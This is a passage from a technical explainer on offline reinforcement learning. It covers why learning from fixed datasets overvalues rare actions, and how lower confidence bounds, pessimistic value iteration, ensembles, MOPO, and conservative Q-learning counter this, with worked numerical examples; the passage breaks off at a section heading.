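# Pessimism and KL Regularisation in Offline Reinforcement Learning

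## Why learning from a fixed dataset overvalues rare actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from rewards. In its usual, online form, the program acts, observes what follows and adjusts, over many rounds. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns a rule for future decisions without acting, only from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses medicine as one of its motivating examples. Hospitals hold long records of the treatments physicians chose, and no clinician would let a half-trained program treat patients to gather more.

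A program that only copied the records would do about as well as the people who made them. To do better, it must sometimes choose differently, and it then relies on estimates of the value of actions that appear rarely or never in the records. Those estimates can be badly wrong, and a program that always takes the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

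### States, actions and the Bellman backup

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the system moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. In the medical case the state might be a patient's symptoms and test results, the action a drug, and the reward some measure of recovery. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The policy that produced the dataset is called the behaviour policy. It may come from a physician, an older program or a mixture of several sources, and often nobody knows its exact probabilities.

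The Q-value of an action, Q(s,a), is the expected total future reward of taking a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. With the Q-values of the best policy in hand, acting well would only require picking the largest one in each state. Q-learning estimates them by repeating an operation called the Bellman backup. For each record (s, a, r, s′) it computes a target,

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

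and moves the estimate of Q(s,a) towards it. If the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and the two actions available in s′ have estimated values of 5 and 2, the target is 4.5. The backup thus builds one estimate out of others, a practice known as bootstrapping.

A learner could avoid bootstrapping by reweighting whole recorded sequences, giving more weight to those the new policy would have been more likely to produce. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows that if the new policy takes some action up to C times as often as the behaviour policy did, the weight on a sequence of H steps can reach C to the power H. For example, suppose a problem has a single state and two actions, the behaviour policy flips a fair coin, and the new policy always takes the first action. Over 20 steps, a sequence that takes the first action every time gets a weight of 2 to the power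 20, about a million, while nearly every recorded sequence gets a weight of zero. Bootstrapping avoids this growth because it works one step at a time, and it underlies the most popular family of algorithms for estimating values.

### The missing action in the target

Each record contains s, a, r and s′, but not a′. The maximum in the target is over every action available in s′, including those the behaviour policy never took there. The Q-function, usually a neural network fitted to the records, still returns a value for these out-of-distribution actions, but nothing in its training has corrected that value.

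Levine and colleagues point out that during training only the actions can be unfamiliar, since every state at which the backup evaluates the Q-function comes from the data. After training, the policy can also drift into states the behaviour policy seldom met. They illustrate this with a result from imitation learning. Even if every record is labelled with the optimal action, the number of mistakes a learned policy makes over H steps can grow with the square of H when the data are fixed, but grows only in proportion to H when the learner can collect labels in the states it visits. The term "distribution shift" covers differences in both states and actions between the data and what the learned policy would do.

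Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake in the values extrapolation error. They attribute it to missing data, to samples too small to show accurately where an action with random outcomes leads, and to training that weights each record equally. With equal weighting, the network can be accurate on common actions but inaccurate on the ones the new policy prefers.

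These errors can be positive or negative, but taking the maximum over actions tends to select overestimated values and leave out underestimated ones. The errors that enter the target are therefore mostly positive.

### An example with three actions

The sorting can occur without a neural network or a second time step. For example, the learner might have a dataset of 1,000 records from a one-step problem, in which it chooses one of three actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

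| Action | Records | Observed mean reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | close to 0.60 |
| B | 95 | 0.55 | close to 0.55 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A greedy learner, which picks the action with the highest observed mean, chooses C. C's observed mean is 0.80, but choosing it yields a reward of 0.30, half of what A would have yielded.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) calls this kind of loss "spurious correlation", a link between how uncertain an estimate is and whether the learner acts on it. The paper divides the shortfall of any offline algorithm into spurious correlation, optimisation error, and intrinsic uncertainty (the data may lack information about what the best policy does). Spurious correlation appears even in one-step problems like this one. The dataset here has 900 records of the best action, so intrinsic uncertainty hardly matters,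 and the whole loss of 0.30 comes from choosing C. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that actions well inside the dataset also differ in uncertainty, and that a greedy choice can favour the less certain ones.

An error as large as C's is unlikely for any one action but likely to occur somewhere when a learner compares many. If each reward is either 0 or 1, C's observed mean comes from four successes in five trials, and an action with a true value of 0.30 does that well about 3 per cent of the time. A learner that compares a hundred such actions, each with five records, has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks as good as C. In robot control, where an action is a set of continuous motor commands, the number of possible actions is unlimited.

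### How the error reaches earlier states

In a problem with many steps, the overestimate spreads to earlier states. Suppose the three actions are the choices in some late state s′. The backup uses a value of 0.80 for s′ instead of the correct 0.60, so with γ at 0.9 the state before it receives 0.72 instead of 0.54, and the one before that 0.65 instead of 0.49. Even if the dataset has many records of the path to s′, the values along it will be wrong because the targets were wrong.

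Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put this into an inequality. Write ζₖ(s,a) for the total error of the estimate after k rounds of backups, and δₖ(s,a) for the new error that round k adds by failing to match its own target. Then

ζₖ(s,a) ≤ δₖ(s,a) + γ · max over a′ of the expected ζₖ₋₁(s′,a′).

Each round of training multiplies the bound on the previous error by γ and adds a new error, δ. If δ is 0.1 in every round and γ is 0.99, the bound rises towards 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Kumar and colleagues expect δ to be especially large for out-of-distribution actions, because training never directly reduces the error there.

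The failure can occur even with flawless data. Fujimoto and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the only reward, 1, comes from taking action 1 in state 0. The best policy alternates between taking action 1 in state 0 and taking action 0 in state 1 to return. The dataset contains only these two moves. The researchers apply an older method that estimates the value of an action in an unfamiliar state from records of the same action in other states. With γ = 0.9, it assigns 5.26 to action 1 and 4.74 to action 0 in both states. Both values are correct for the recorded moves. But because action 1 has the higher value, the learner also chooses it in state 1, where it earns no reward, and repeats it forever.

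With neural networks, the estimated values can far exceed the returns the policy actually gets. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The returns were negative while the estimated Q-values were large and positive. Bigger datasets did not close the gap, which suggests that overfitting was not the cause, since overfitting should ease with more data. The runs do resemble overfitting in one respect, which is that the return first rises and then falls as training continues.

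An online learner that overrates C takes C and gets lower rewards than it estimated, which corrects the estimate. Starting from the five records above, about four more trials averaging 0.30 bring C's mean below A's, and the learner switches. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help online, because they lead the learner to explore where it has little data. Offline, C has the same five records however long training runs, and each further round of backups copies the error into more states.

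### The experiment on extrapolation error

The same paper by Fujimoto and colleagues reports the experiment that made the problem widely known. The experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions that maximise them. In each condition, one DDPG agent, the behavioural agent, produced the data, and a second learned from those data without acting in the environment. Each test ran for a million steps with five random seeds.

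In the first condition, the behavioural agent trained for a million steps, with heavy random noise added to its actions for variety, and the second agent learned from all of that experience. In another, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing dataset. In the last, the second agent learned from a million steps of good behaviour by a fully trained expert agent.

The offline agent did much worse than the behavioural agent every time, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side condition is the most informative because the two agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in which of them had chosen the actions, yet the gap appeared in every trial. With expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

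*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up, tested algorithms on Atari games, which have a small set of discrete actions. Existing methods again performed worse than the policy that had produced the data, so the continuous actions of robot control are not the only cause of this failure.

This failure does not always occur. Fujimoto and colleagues found that plain DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour. These tasks are small enough for random actions to cover nearly all the possibilities. Levine and colleagues cite a robotic grasping system that learned effective strategies by ordinary Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online practice improved it considerably. These cases appear to differ from Hopper in how well the data cover the actions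 the learner might come to prefer.

### Coverage and KL divergence

Theorists measure this with a coefficient C (unrelated to action C). It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often a given policy would visit a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. In the three-action example, the data frequencies are 0.90, 0.095 and 0.005. The coefficient is therefore 1.11 (1/0.90) for a policy that always takes A, 10.5 for one that always takes B, and 200 for one that always takes C. It is 1, the minimum, for a policy identical to the behaviour policy, and infinite for one that takes an action with no records.

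Single-policy coverage requires a modest coefficient for one target policy, usually the best one, while all-policy coverage requires it for every candidate policy. In the example dataset, the coefficient is 1.11 for the target policy but 200 across all policies. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, uses the game of Go to show how severe the all-policy requirement can be. Almost every position is reachable under some policy, so even perfectly uniform data would have a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. But single-policy coverage does not protect a greedy learner, which can abandon a well-covered good action for a poorly covered bad one, as happens with C.

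A second measure compares the policies themselves. The KL divergence of a policy π from another policy is the average, over the actions π takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

KL = sum over a of π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, which the learner is penalised for leaving. It can be the behaviour policy but need not be. If it is, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.11 for always taking A, 2.35 for always taking B, and 5.30 for always taking C.

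KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the coverage coefficient is large. A policy that takes A 90 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C has a divergence of only 0.08, but it takes C ten times as often as C appears in the data. The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the reference. If the reference gives each action a probability of one third, always taking A and always taking C both have a divergence of 1.10, so the penalty would not distinguish the safe choice from the bad one.

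The two main remedies for overvaluing rare actions are pessimism and regularisation. Pessimism lowers the estimated values of actions that are rare in the dataset, either by subtracting a margin for uncertainty (lower confidence bounds) or by adding a term to the training loss (conservative Q-learning). Regularisation penalises the policy for moving away from the behaviour policy or another reference policy, usually with a KL divergence.

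## Lower confidence bounds

A lower confidence bound (LCB) is an estimate minus a penalty large enough that the true value lies above the result with high probability. A pessimistic learner compares actions by their lower bounds, so an action with few records needs a much higher estimate than a familiar one to be chosen. Online algorithms often add a similar margin instead of subtracting it, which leads them to try uncertain actions and collect data about them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as this online strategy with the sign reversed, since an offline learner cannot collect the data that would correct an overestimate. The drawback, according to the same survey, is that the learner also avoids good actions that are poorly recorded.

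### The three-action example with a penalty

For rewards between 0 and 1, a suitable penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent observations is likely to stray from the true mean. With three actions it is

b(a) = √( ln(6/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) is the number of records of action a, and δ is the accepted probability that any of the bounds fails. The 6 is twice the number of actions, because each estimate can be too high or too low. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use this penalty for any number of actions. With δ = 0.1, the dataset of 1,000 records gives the following bounds.

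| Action | Records | Observed mean | Penalty | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | close to 0.60 |
| B | 95 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 | close to 0.55 |
| C | 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The learner now chooses A and avoids the greedy learner's loss of 0.30. It would choose C if C had 34 records and still averaged 0.80, because C's lower bound would then exceed A's.

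A short argument shows that this was not luck. Write a* for the best action and â for the chosen one, and suppose every true value lies within b of its observed mean, which happens with probability at least 0.9. Then

true value of â ≥ lower bound of â ≥ lower bound of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2b(a*).

The middle step holds because the learner picks the action with the highest lower bound. The last step holds because the observed mean of a* can be too low by at most b(a*), and the penalty subtracts another b(a*). The loss is therefore at most 2b(a*), or 0.095 here. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard this inequality as folklore. Under the same assumption, the bound on a greedy learner's loss is only b(a*) + b(â), which is 0.69 if â is C. Both guarantees depend on how well the data cover the best action, but the greedy one also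 depends on how well they cover the action with the highest observed mean.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Problems with several steps need a penalty at every step. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, by Jin, Yang and Wang, introduced pessimistic value iteration for this purpose. It assumes a fixed number of steps H and rewards between 0 and 1, and it works backwards from the end:

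1. Set the value of every state after the last step to 0.
2. At step h, starting with h = H, estimate from the data the reward of each action plus the expected value of the state it leads to. This is the estimated backup. Compute a penalty b_h(s,a) for it as well.
3. Subtract the penalty from the estimated backup to get Q_h(s,a).
4. Raise negative results to 0, and cut any result above H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps could pay.
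5. Let the policy at step h take the action with the highest Q_h in each state.
6. Store that highest value as the value of the state, V_h(s), and repeat from line 2 for step h − 1.

Line 2 uses state values that are already pessimistic, so pessimism propagates to earlier states as overestimates did. If the three actions are the choices in a late state s′, the value passed back from s′ is now 0.55 instead of 0.80, against a correct value of 0.60, and line 2 subtracts further penalties at earlier states. The estimate in line 2 can come from an explicit transition model, but pessimistic Q-learning makes the same subtraction without one.

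The proof requires one thing of the penalty. With high probability, the estimated backup must lie within b_h(s,a) of the exact backup, for all states, actions and steps at once. The exact backup uses the same V_{h+1} but the true rewards and transitions. Let ι_h(s,a) be the exact backup minus Q_h(s,a). Then

0 ≤ ι_h(s,a) ≤ 2b_h(s,a).

The left inequality holds because the estimate exceeds the exact backup by at most b_h, and line 3 subtracts b_h. The right inequality holds because the estimate is at most b_h below the exact backup before the subtraction, which lowers it by another b_h. The truncation in line 4 preserves both inequalities because the exact backup also lies between 0 and H − h + 1.

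Jin, Yang and Wang then split the loss of the learned policy π̂ against the best policy π* into three sums over the steps:

loss = − Σ E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ E_π*[ι_h] + Σ E_π*[Q_h(s_h, π*) − Q_h(s_h, π̂)].

Here E_π denotes an average over the states and actions that π visits, and Q_h(s, π) is the average of Q_h over the actions π takes in s. These are the spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimisation error of the previous section. Pessimism makes ι_h nonnegative everywhere, so the spurious correlation cannot add to the loss. The optimisation error cannot add to it either, because π̂ takes the action with the highest Q_h. Only the middle sum is left, and so

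loss ≤ 2 Σ E_π*[b_h(s_h, a_h)].

The average is over the state-action pairs that π* visits, not those that the learned policy visits. If the data contain those pairs often enough, their penalties are small and so is the loss, even if the data are sparse elsewhere. This is why single-policy coverage suffices. When penalties shrink as 1/√N(s,a), a coverage coefficient of C gives a loss of order √(C/N) for a problem of fixed size. The learner does not need to know which pairs π* visits. It can also outperform the policy that produced the data, since records of a common but poor action do no harm.

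The three-sum argument also works when the comparison policy is not optimal. For one-step problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the learner does nearly as well as any action the data cover. The theorem also allows the behaviour policy to change during data collection, as when an earlier learning program produced the records. Jin, Yang and Wang add a lower bound for linear models, defined below. For any algorithm, there is a problem and a dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant fraction of the same sum along the path of π*, without the penalty's multiplier. Pessimism therefore matches the lower bound up to that multiplier, which grows with the horizon and the number of features.

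### How the required data grow with coverage and horizon

Rashidinejad and colleagues worked out how the loss depends on C, the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. They prove that the greedy rule can fail as it does in the three-action example, however large the dataset. For every dataset size from 500 records upwards, there is a problem with C no larger than 1.1 on which the greedy rule loses nearly 0.3 on average. On such problems, the LCB rule's loss falls roughly as 1/√N.

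The LCB rule is not always the best choice. When C is below 2 in a one-state problem, the best action makes up more than half the records, so a learner could copy the most frequent action. Copying would work on the three-action dataset, because A is also the most common action there. The error of copying falls exponentially with N, and no single setting of δ lets the LCB rule match that rate and also do well at larger C. But copying fails completely once C exceeds 2, and C is seldom known beforehand. The trade-off disappears when there are at least two states and each decision still lasts one step. With S states, the LCB rule achieves a loss of order √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N, up to logarithms, and no method can do better in the worst case. For data from an expert, C is 1 and only S/N remains, which comes from states where the best action never appears in the data.

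Problems with longer horizons require more data. In the analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the number of records that pessimistic value iteration needs grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁵, while their lower bound for any algorithm grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. When γ is 0.99, these two terms differ by a factor of 10,000.

Much of the excess pessimism comes from the penalty. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible outcomes. Over a horizon of H steps, it gives a state-action pair with n records a penalty of about H/√n, even if the pair nearly always leads to the same result. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this "overly pessimistic". A Bernstein penalty replaces the range with σ, the standard deviation of the reward plus next-state value, and is about σ/√n. If values range from 0 to 100 but an action's outcomes have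 a standard deviation of only 5, the Bernstein penalty is about twenty times smaller than the Hoeffding penalty.

Penalties based on variance rather than range also reduce the number of records needed for the whole path. Range-based penalties of H/√n, added over H steps, come to H²/√n, so the required number of records grows as H⁴. The variances along a path add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most about H², so the standard deviations over the H steps sum to at most about H√H and the required number grows as H³. For discounted problems, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, reports that Li and colleagues had already reached this H³ rate, the best possible, for problems without a KL penalty.

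A learner also has to estimate the variance, and its estimate can be too low when the sample is small. Five identical outcomes have a sample variance of zero, which would remove the penalty where data are scarcest. The penalty therefore needs a floor. Liu uses the larger of 4σ̂√(L/n) and 16HL/n, where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and L is a logarithmic factor. The floor, 16HL/n, falls faster than the other term as records accumulate, so it matters mainly for pairs with few records. It also guarantees that repeated backups converge to a single solution, which can fail if the learner adds the two terms instead of taking the larger.

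### Penalties without counts

None of these formulas works when the learner never sees the same state twice, as in robot control with continuous measurements. The estimate for one state-action pair must use records of similar pairs, and the penalty has to depend on how much those records help.

For linear models there is an exact formula. Describe each pair by a vector of d known features φ(s,a), and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Jin, Yang and Wang fit the backup by regression and set

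b(s,a) = β √( φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ), with Λ = Σ φφᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the recorded pairs, λ is a small constant (they use 1), I is the identity matrix and β is a multiplier. The square root is small when the data contain many feature vectors in the same direction as φ(s,a). If every pair has its own feature, the square root reduces to 1/√(N(s,a) + λ), the familiar dependence on counts.

For example, suppose the model treats a drug's effect as a straight line in the dose, so that φ is (1, dose), and the dataset holds 50 patients at dose 1 and 50 at dose 3. The penalty is about 0.14β at the recorded doses, 0.10β at dose 2, which nobody received, and 0.79β at dose 10. The penalty is smallest at dose 2 because two well-measured points fix the middle of a line precisely. But if the effect has a sharp peak or dip at dose 2, the estimate there can be badly wrong, because the penalty reflects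 only uncertainty about the line's intercept and slope, not the possibility that the effect isn't linear.

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop the separate penalties. They start with a class of candidate Q-functions, and for each policy π they keep every candidate f that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation for π on the data. The lowest value that any surviving candidate gives to the starting state is the pessimistic estimate for π, and the learner returns the policy whose estimate is highest:

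π̂ = argmax over π of min over surviving f of f(s₀, π).

Separate penalties assume the worst at every state-action pair at once, but there may be no single Q-function that is so low everywhere and still fits the data. In this method, a candidate Q-function that is low at one state must also be low at the states leading to it, or it fails the Bellman test on the data. With linear models and few actions, the method needs less data than the previous formula by a factor of about d, the feature dimension.

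The minimum is a valid lower bound only if the true Q-function of π, or a close approximation, is among the remaining candidates. If the function class contains neither, all the remaining candidates may be too high. Finding the best policy this way is also computationally inefficient, and Xie and colleagues' practical version has somewhat weaker guarantees.

### Ensembles and learned models

Methods that use neural networks usually replace the count with the disagreement among several networks. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) presents two such methods, SAC-N and EDAC. SAC-N runs soft actor-critic with N separately initialised Q-networks and uses the lowest of their values in the target. If the networks' values for an action are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the lowest of two is on average 0.56σ below the mean, the lowest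 of ten 1.54σ and the lowest of a hundred 2.51σ. Adding networks therefore has a similar effect to raising the multiplier on σ in a lower confidence bound. EDAC adds a training term that discourages the networks from responding in the same way to changes in the action, so it needs fewer networks to get a useful spread.

Disagreement between networks can miss real uncertainty in two ways. First, networks with the same design and training data may extrapolate alike and so share an overestimate. Second, they may agree even when the sample is small. In the three-action example, every network trained on C's five records would predict 0.80, the value that fits those records best, so C would receive no penalty. Training each network on a different random resample of the records would produce a spread of about 0.18, still far below the Hoeffding penalty of 0.64.

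Model-based methods apply the penalty to rewards. *MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimisation, first learns a model that predicts the next state. It then trains a policy inside the model by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each predicted reward r̂ replaced by

r̂(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where u(s,a) measures how wrong the model may be and λ (unrelated to the constant in the linear formula) sets the strength. Ordinary training adds up these deductions along simulated paths, so a policy pays for every step it takes where the model is unreliable. The theorem assumes that u is an upper limit on the model's true error. Under that assumption the learned policy does about as well as any policy that keeps to places where u is small, which resembles the guarantee for pessimistic value iteration.

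In practice nobody can check the assumption. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the true error depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the learner has to bound or approximate it. MOPO approximates it with an ensemble of models, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state.

Descriptions differ on what this approximation measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the penalty in methods of this type as disagreement between the models, which reflects a lack of data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the original MOPO experiments tried only an estimator of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the environment itself, and that later work compared alternatives. If an action's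 outcome depends on a coin flip, its predicted standard deviation stays large even after a million records, and so does a penalty based on predicted noise. That penalty is small when a model confidently predicts a wrong outcome for an action that rarely appears in the data. Pessimism requires a larger penalty for the action with less data.

### Why users set the multiplier by hand

A penalty has a shape, which ranks state-action pairs by uncertainty, and a scale, which sets its overall size. The proofs give both, but their scale has to hold in the worst case. For one-step problems with several states, Rashidinejad and colleagues use b(s,a) = √(2000 ln(2S|A|/δ)/N(s,a)), where |A| is the number of actions. With two states, three actions and δ = 0.1, a pair with 900 records gets a penalty of about 3.3, although no reward exceeds 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 would take about 3.8 million records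 of that pair.

Other formulas contain quantities that the user does not know. In the linear model, β equals c·d·H times the square root of a logarithm, for some constant c that the theorem does not specify. β is this large partly because the learner computes the next-state values from the same data it uses to estimate their error. Splitting the data by step reduces the factor d to √d, but leaves fewer records for each step. For a neural network, there is no agreed definition of d. Xie and colleagues' tolerance for Bellman error has one term with a constant of 139 and another equal to 39 times the error of the best candidate function, which a user would have to know in advance. If values run from 0 to 100, the logarithmic factor is 20 and there are 10,000 records, the first term alone admits functions whose typical Bellman error is about 53. For ensembles and for MOPO's models, there is no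 derived scale. Model error can also be in units such as joint angles, which λ must convert into units of reward.

Users therefore keep the shape of the penalty and choose its scale. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which adapts MOPO to physical robots, treats the multiplier λ as a free setting. In the three-action example, any multiplier above about 0.34 on the Hoeffding penalty is enough to prefer A to C, so the theoretical value of 1 is more than enough. But if B's true value and observed mean were both 0.70, a multiplier of 1 would give B a lower bound of 0.553 and A a lower bound of 0.552, a near tie. At 2 the learner would choose A and lose 0.10. As Rashidinejad and colleagues observe, a multiplier near zero reproduces the greedy rule, and a very large one makes the learner copy the most frequent action.

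If the penalty's scale is set by hand, the bound no longer has a stated probability of holding. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that MOPO should in theory make only safe improvements on the behaviour policy if its uncertainty is well calibrated and λ is well chosen, but that it often fails to reach expert performance when the dataset contains expert behaviour. This is an observation from an applied paper, not a controlled test, but it is consistent with a penalty whose shape or scale is wrong.

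### Greedy and optimistic rules in batch bandits

Xiao and colleagues question whether the theory singles out pessimism at all. They study one-state problems with k actions, known as batch bandits, and consider every rule that picks the action with the highest

observed mean + α/√n.

A negative α gives the LCB rule, α = 0 gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule that picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). For fixed counts, they prove that no rule can guarantee a worst-case loss below the order of 1/√n_min, where n_min is the count of the least recorded action, and that all three rules achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor. In that sense each rule is minimax optimal, meaning that its worst case is about as good as any rule's can be.

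This is because the worst case allows any action to be the best one, including the rarest. If C's true value were 0.90 instead of 0.30, the same five records could easily have occurred. The LCB rule would still choose A and lose 0.30, while the other two rules would choose C and lose nothing. Rashidinejad and colleagues reach a different conclusion about greedy learning because they compare only problems where the best action has at least a fixed share of the records. The two results are consistent, and the disagreement is about which set of problems a learner should be designed to handle.

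No algorithm for batch bandits is close to the best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues show that for any rule there is a problem on which it does worse than some other minimax-optimal rule, by an arbitrarily large factor as the data grow. Online bandits do have algorithms that are close to the best on every problem.

The defence of pessimism comes largely from the same paper. Its bounds for particular problems show what each rule needs. The LCB rule needs one good action with many records. The UCB rule needs many records of every action worse than some good action, since otherwise a bad, untested action can have the highest upper bound. The bound for the greedy rule is small only when both conditions hold. The LCB condition is much easier to meet. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each, the LCB bound is smaller than the UCB bound with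 probability at least 99.6 per cent. With two actions, one of them well recorded, the guarantee is only 50 per cent.

Because these are comparisons of upper bounds, Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations. With 100 actions, the LCB rule did best when the behaviour policy often took the best or the tenth-best action, and the UCB rule did best when it rarely took the good actions and spread its choices over the rest. As the number of actions grew, the share of randomly drawn problems on which the LCB rule did best approached 1. Randomly drawn problems may understate the LCB rule's advantage on data from competent people, who tend to repeat actions that work.

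Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion that does distinguish between the rules. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value from the data if that action were known. By this measure, the LCB rule is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the greedy and UCB rules can be arbitrarily worse. The optimality result of Jin, Yang and Wang is similar, since it measures loss relative to the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Both criteria penalise a learner more for missing a good action when the data cover that action well.

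## Conservative Q-learning

A lower confidence bound needs a measure of uncertainty for every action, and no fully reliable measure exists for neural networks. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposed a form of pessimism that does not estimate uncertainty. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the learner tends to choose and raises the Q-values of recorded actions. The two effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in the data, but the lowering is stronger for actions with few records.

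The method is also easy to adopt. It adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm and, unlike most methods that keep the policy close to the data, it does not require fitting a model of the behaviour policy first.

### The loss and its solution in a table

In each round of training, CQL looks for the Q-function that minimises

α · ( E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_π_b[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ · E_D[ (Q(s,a) − backup(s,a))² ].

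All three averages use states from the dataset D. The first is the average Q-value of actions drawn from μ, a distribution that the designer chooses, usually close to the current policy. Minimising the loss lowers these values. The second is the average Q-value of the recorded actions, which come from the behaviour policy π_b. It has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises these values. The weight α sets the strength of both effects. The last average is the ordinary Bellman error, the squared distance between Q and the target computed from the previous round's values.

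If Q is a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, each entry has its own minimum. In a given state, the part of the loss that contains Q(a) is

α(μ(a) − π_b(a)) · Q(a) + ½ π_b(a) · (Q(a) − backup(a))².

Setting the derivative to zero gives α(μ(a) − π_b(a)) + π_b(a)(Q(a) − backup(a)) = 0, and dividing by π_b(a) gives

Q(a) = backup(a) − α( μ(a)/π_b(a) − 1 ).

CQL therefore lowers an action that μ takes more often than the data do, and raises one that μ takes less often.

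In the three-action example, the backups are the observed means (0.60, 0.55 and 0.80) and π_b is (0.90, 0.095, 0.005). Suppose μ always takes C, as the greedy learner does. The ratio μ/π_b is 1/0.005 = 200 for C, so C's value falls by 199α. The ratio is zero for A and B, so their values rise by α. At α = 0.001, A and C both have a value of 0.601, and at any larger α the learner chooses A.

CQL's deduction for C depends on C's share of the records, whereas a count-based penalty depends on how many records C has. If the dataset had a million records in the same proportions, C would have 5,000 of them and its mean would be accurate. The Hoeffding penalty would shrink from 0.64 to 0.02, but CQL with the same α would still subtract 199α. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant whose deduction shrinks as the count grows, but their experiments use the version based on shares.

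### Two lower bounds

The first theorem concerns a simpler loss that leaves out the raising term. Its solution in a table is backup − αμ/π_b, which is never above the backup. Let S[x] be the discounted sum of x over everything π visits from a given starting point, and let n be the number of records of each state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned values satisfy

Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q(s,a) − α · S[μ/π_b] + S[c/√n]

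for every recorded state and every action. The last term allows for sampling error, and c grows with the largest reward, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) and the confidence required. All the Q-values are lower bounds if α times the smallest ratio μ/π_b is at least as large as the largest sampling error. The condition can hold only if μ gives every action some probability, since the smallest ratio is otherwise zero.

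The second theorem restores the raising term and sets μ equal to π, the policy under evaluation. Individual Q-values can now be too high, as A's is when μ always takes C. The average under π is still a lower bound on the policy's value V:

V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α · S[ E_π(π/π_b − 1) ] + S[c/√n].

Kumar and colleagues consider this better than bounding the value of every action, because a learner uses only the average and the extra pessimism is wasted. They also prove that the raising term must use π_b, since with any other distribution the loss would push up the value of some policy.

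The second bound holds only if α exceeds c/√n divided by E_π(π/π_b − 1) in the worst state. In the theorem, n is the number of records in the state, but in the appendix proof it is the number for each state-action pair, which requires a larger α. Without sampling error in the backups, any positive α would be enough.

The required α varies widely between policies. In the three-action example, with the Hoeffding penalty as the sampling error, a policy that always takes C needs an α of only 0.64/199, or about 0.003. A policy that always takes A needs 0.048/0.11, or about 0.43, because it stays close to the data and so receives almost no deduction to offset its sampling error. With α at 0.43, the estimate for always taking C would be about −85, even though no reward is negative. A policy identical to π_b receives no deduction, so no α is large enough for it.

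Both theorems also assume that, in each state, μ takes only actions the dataset records there. To simplify the proofs, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action is recorded at least once in every state in the dataset. The loss has no Bellman error term for an unrecorded action, so it would lower the action's value without limit if μ ever took it, and would otherwise leave the value where it started. In robot control, almost every possible action is unrecorded, so the theorems don't cover the actions that caused the original failure.

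### The log-sum-exp version

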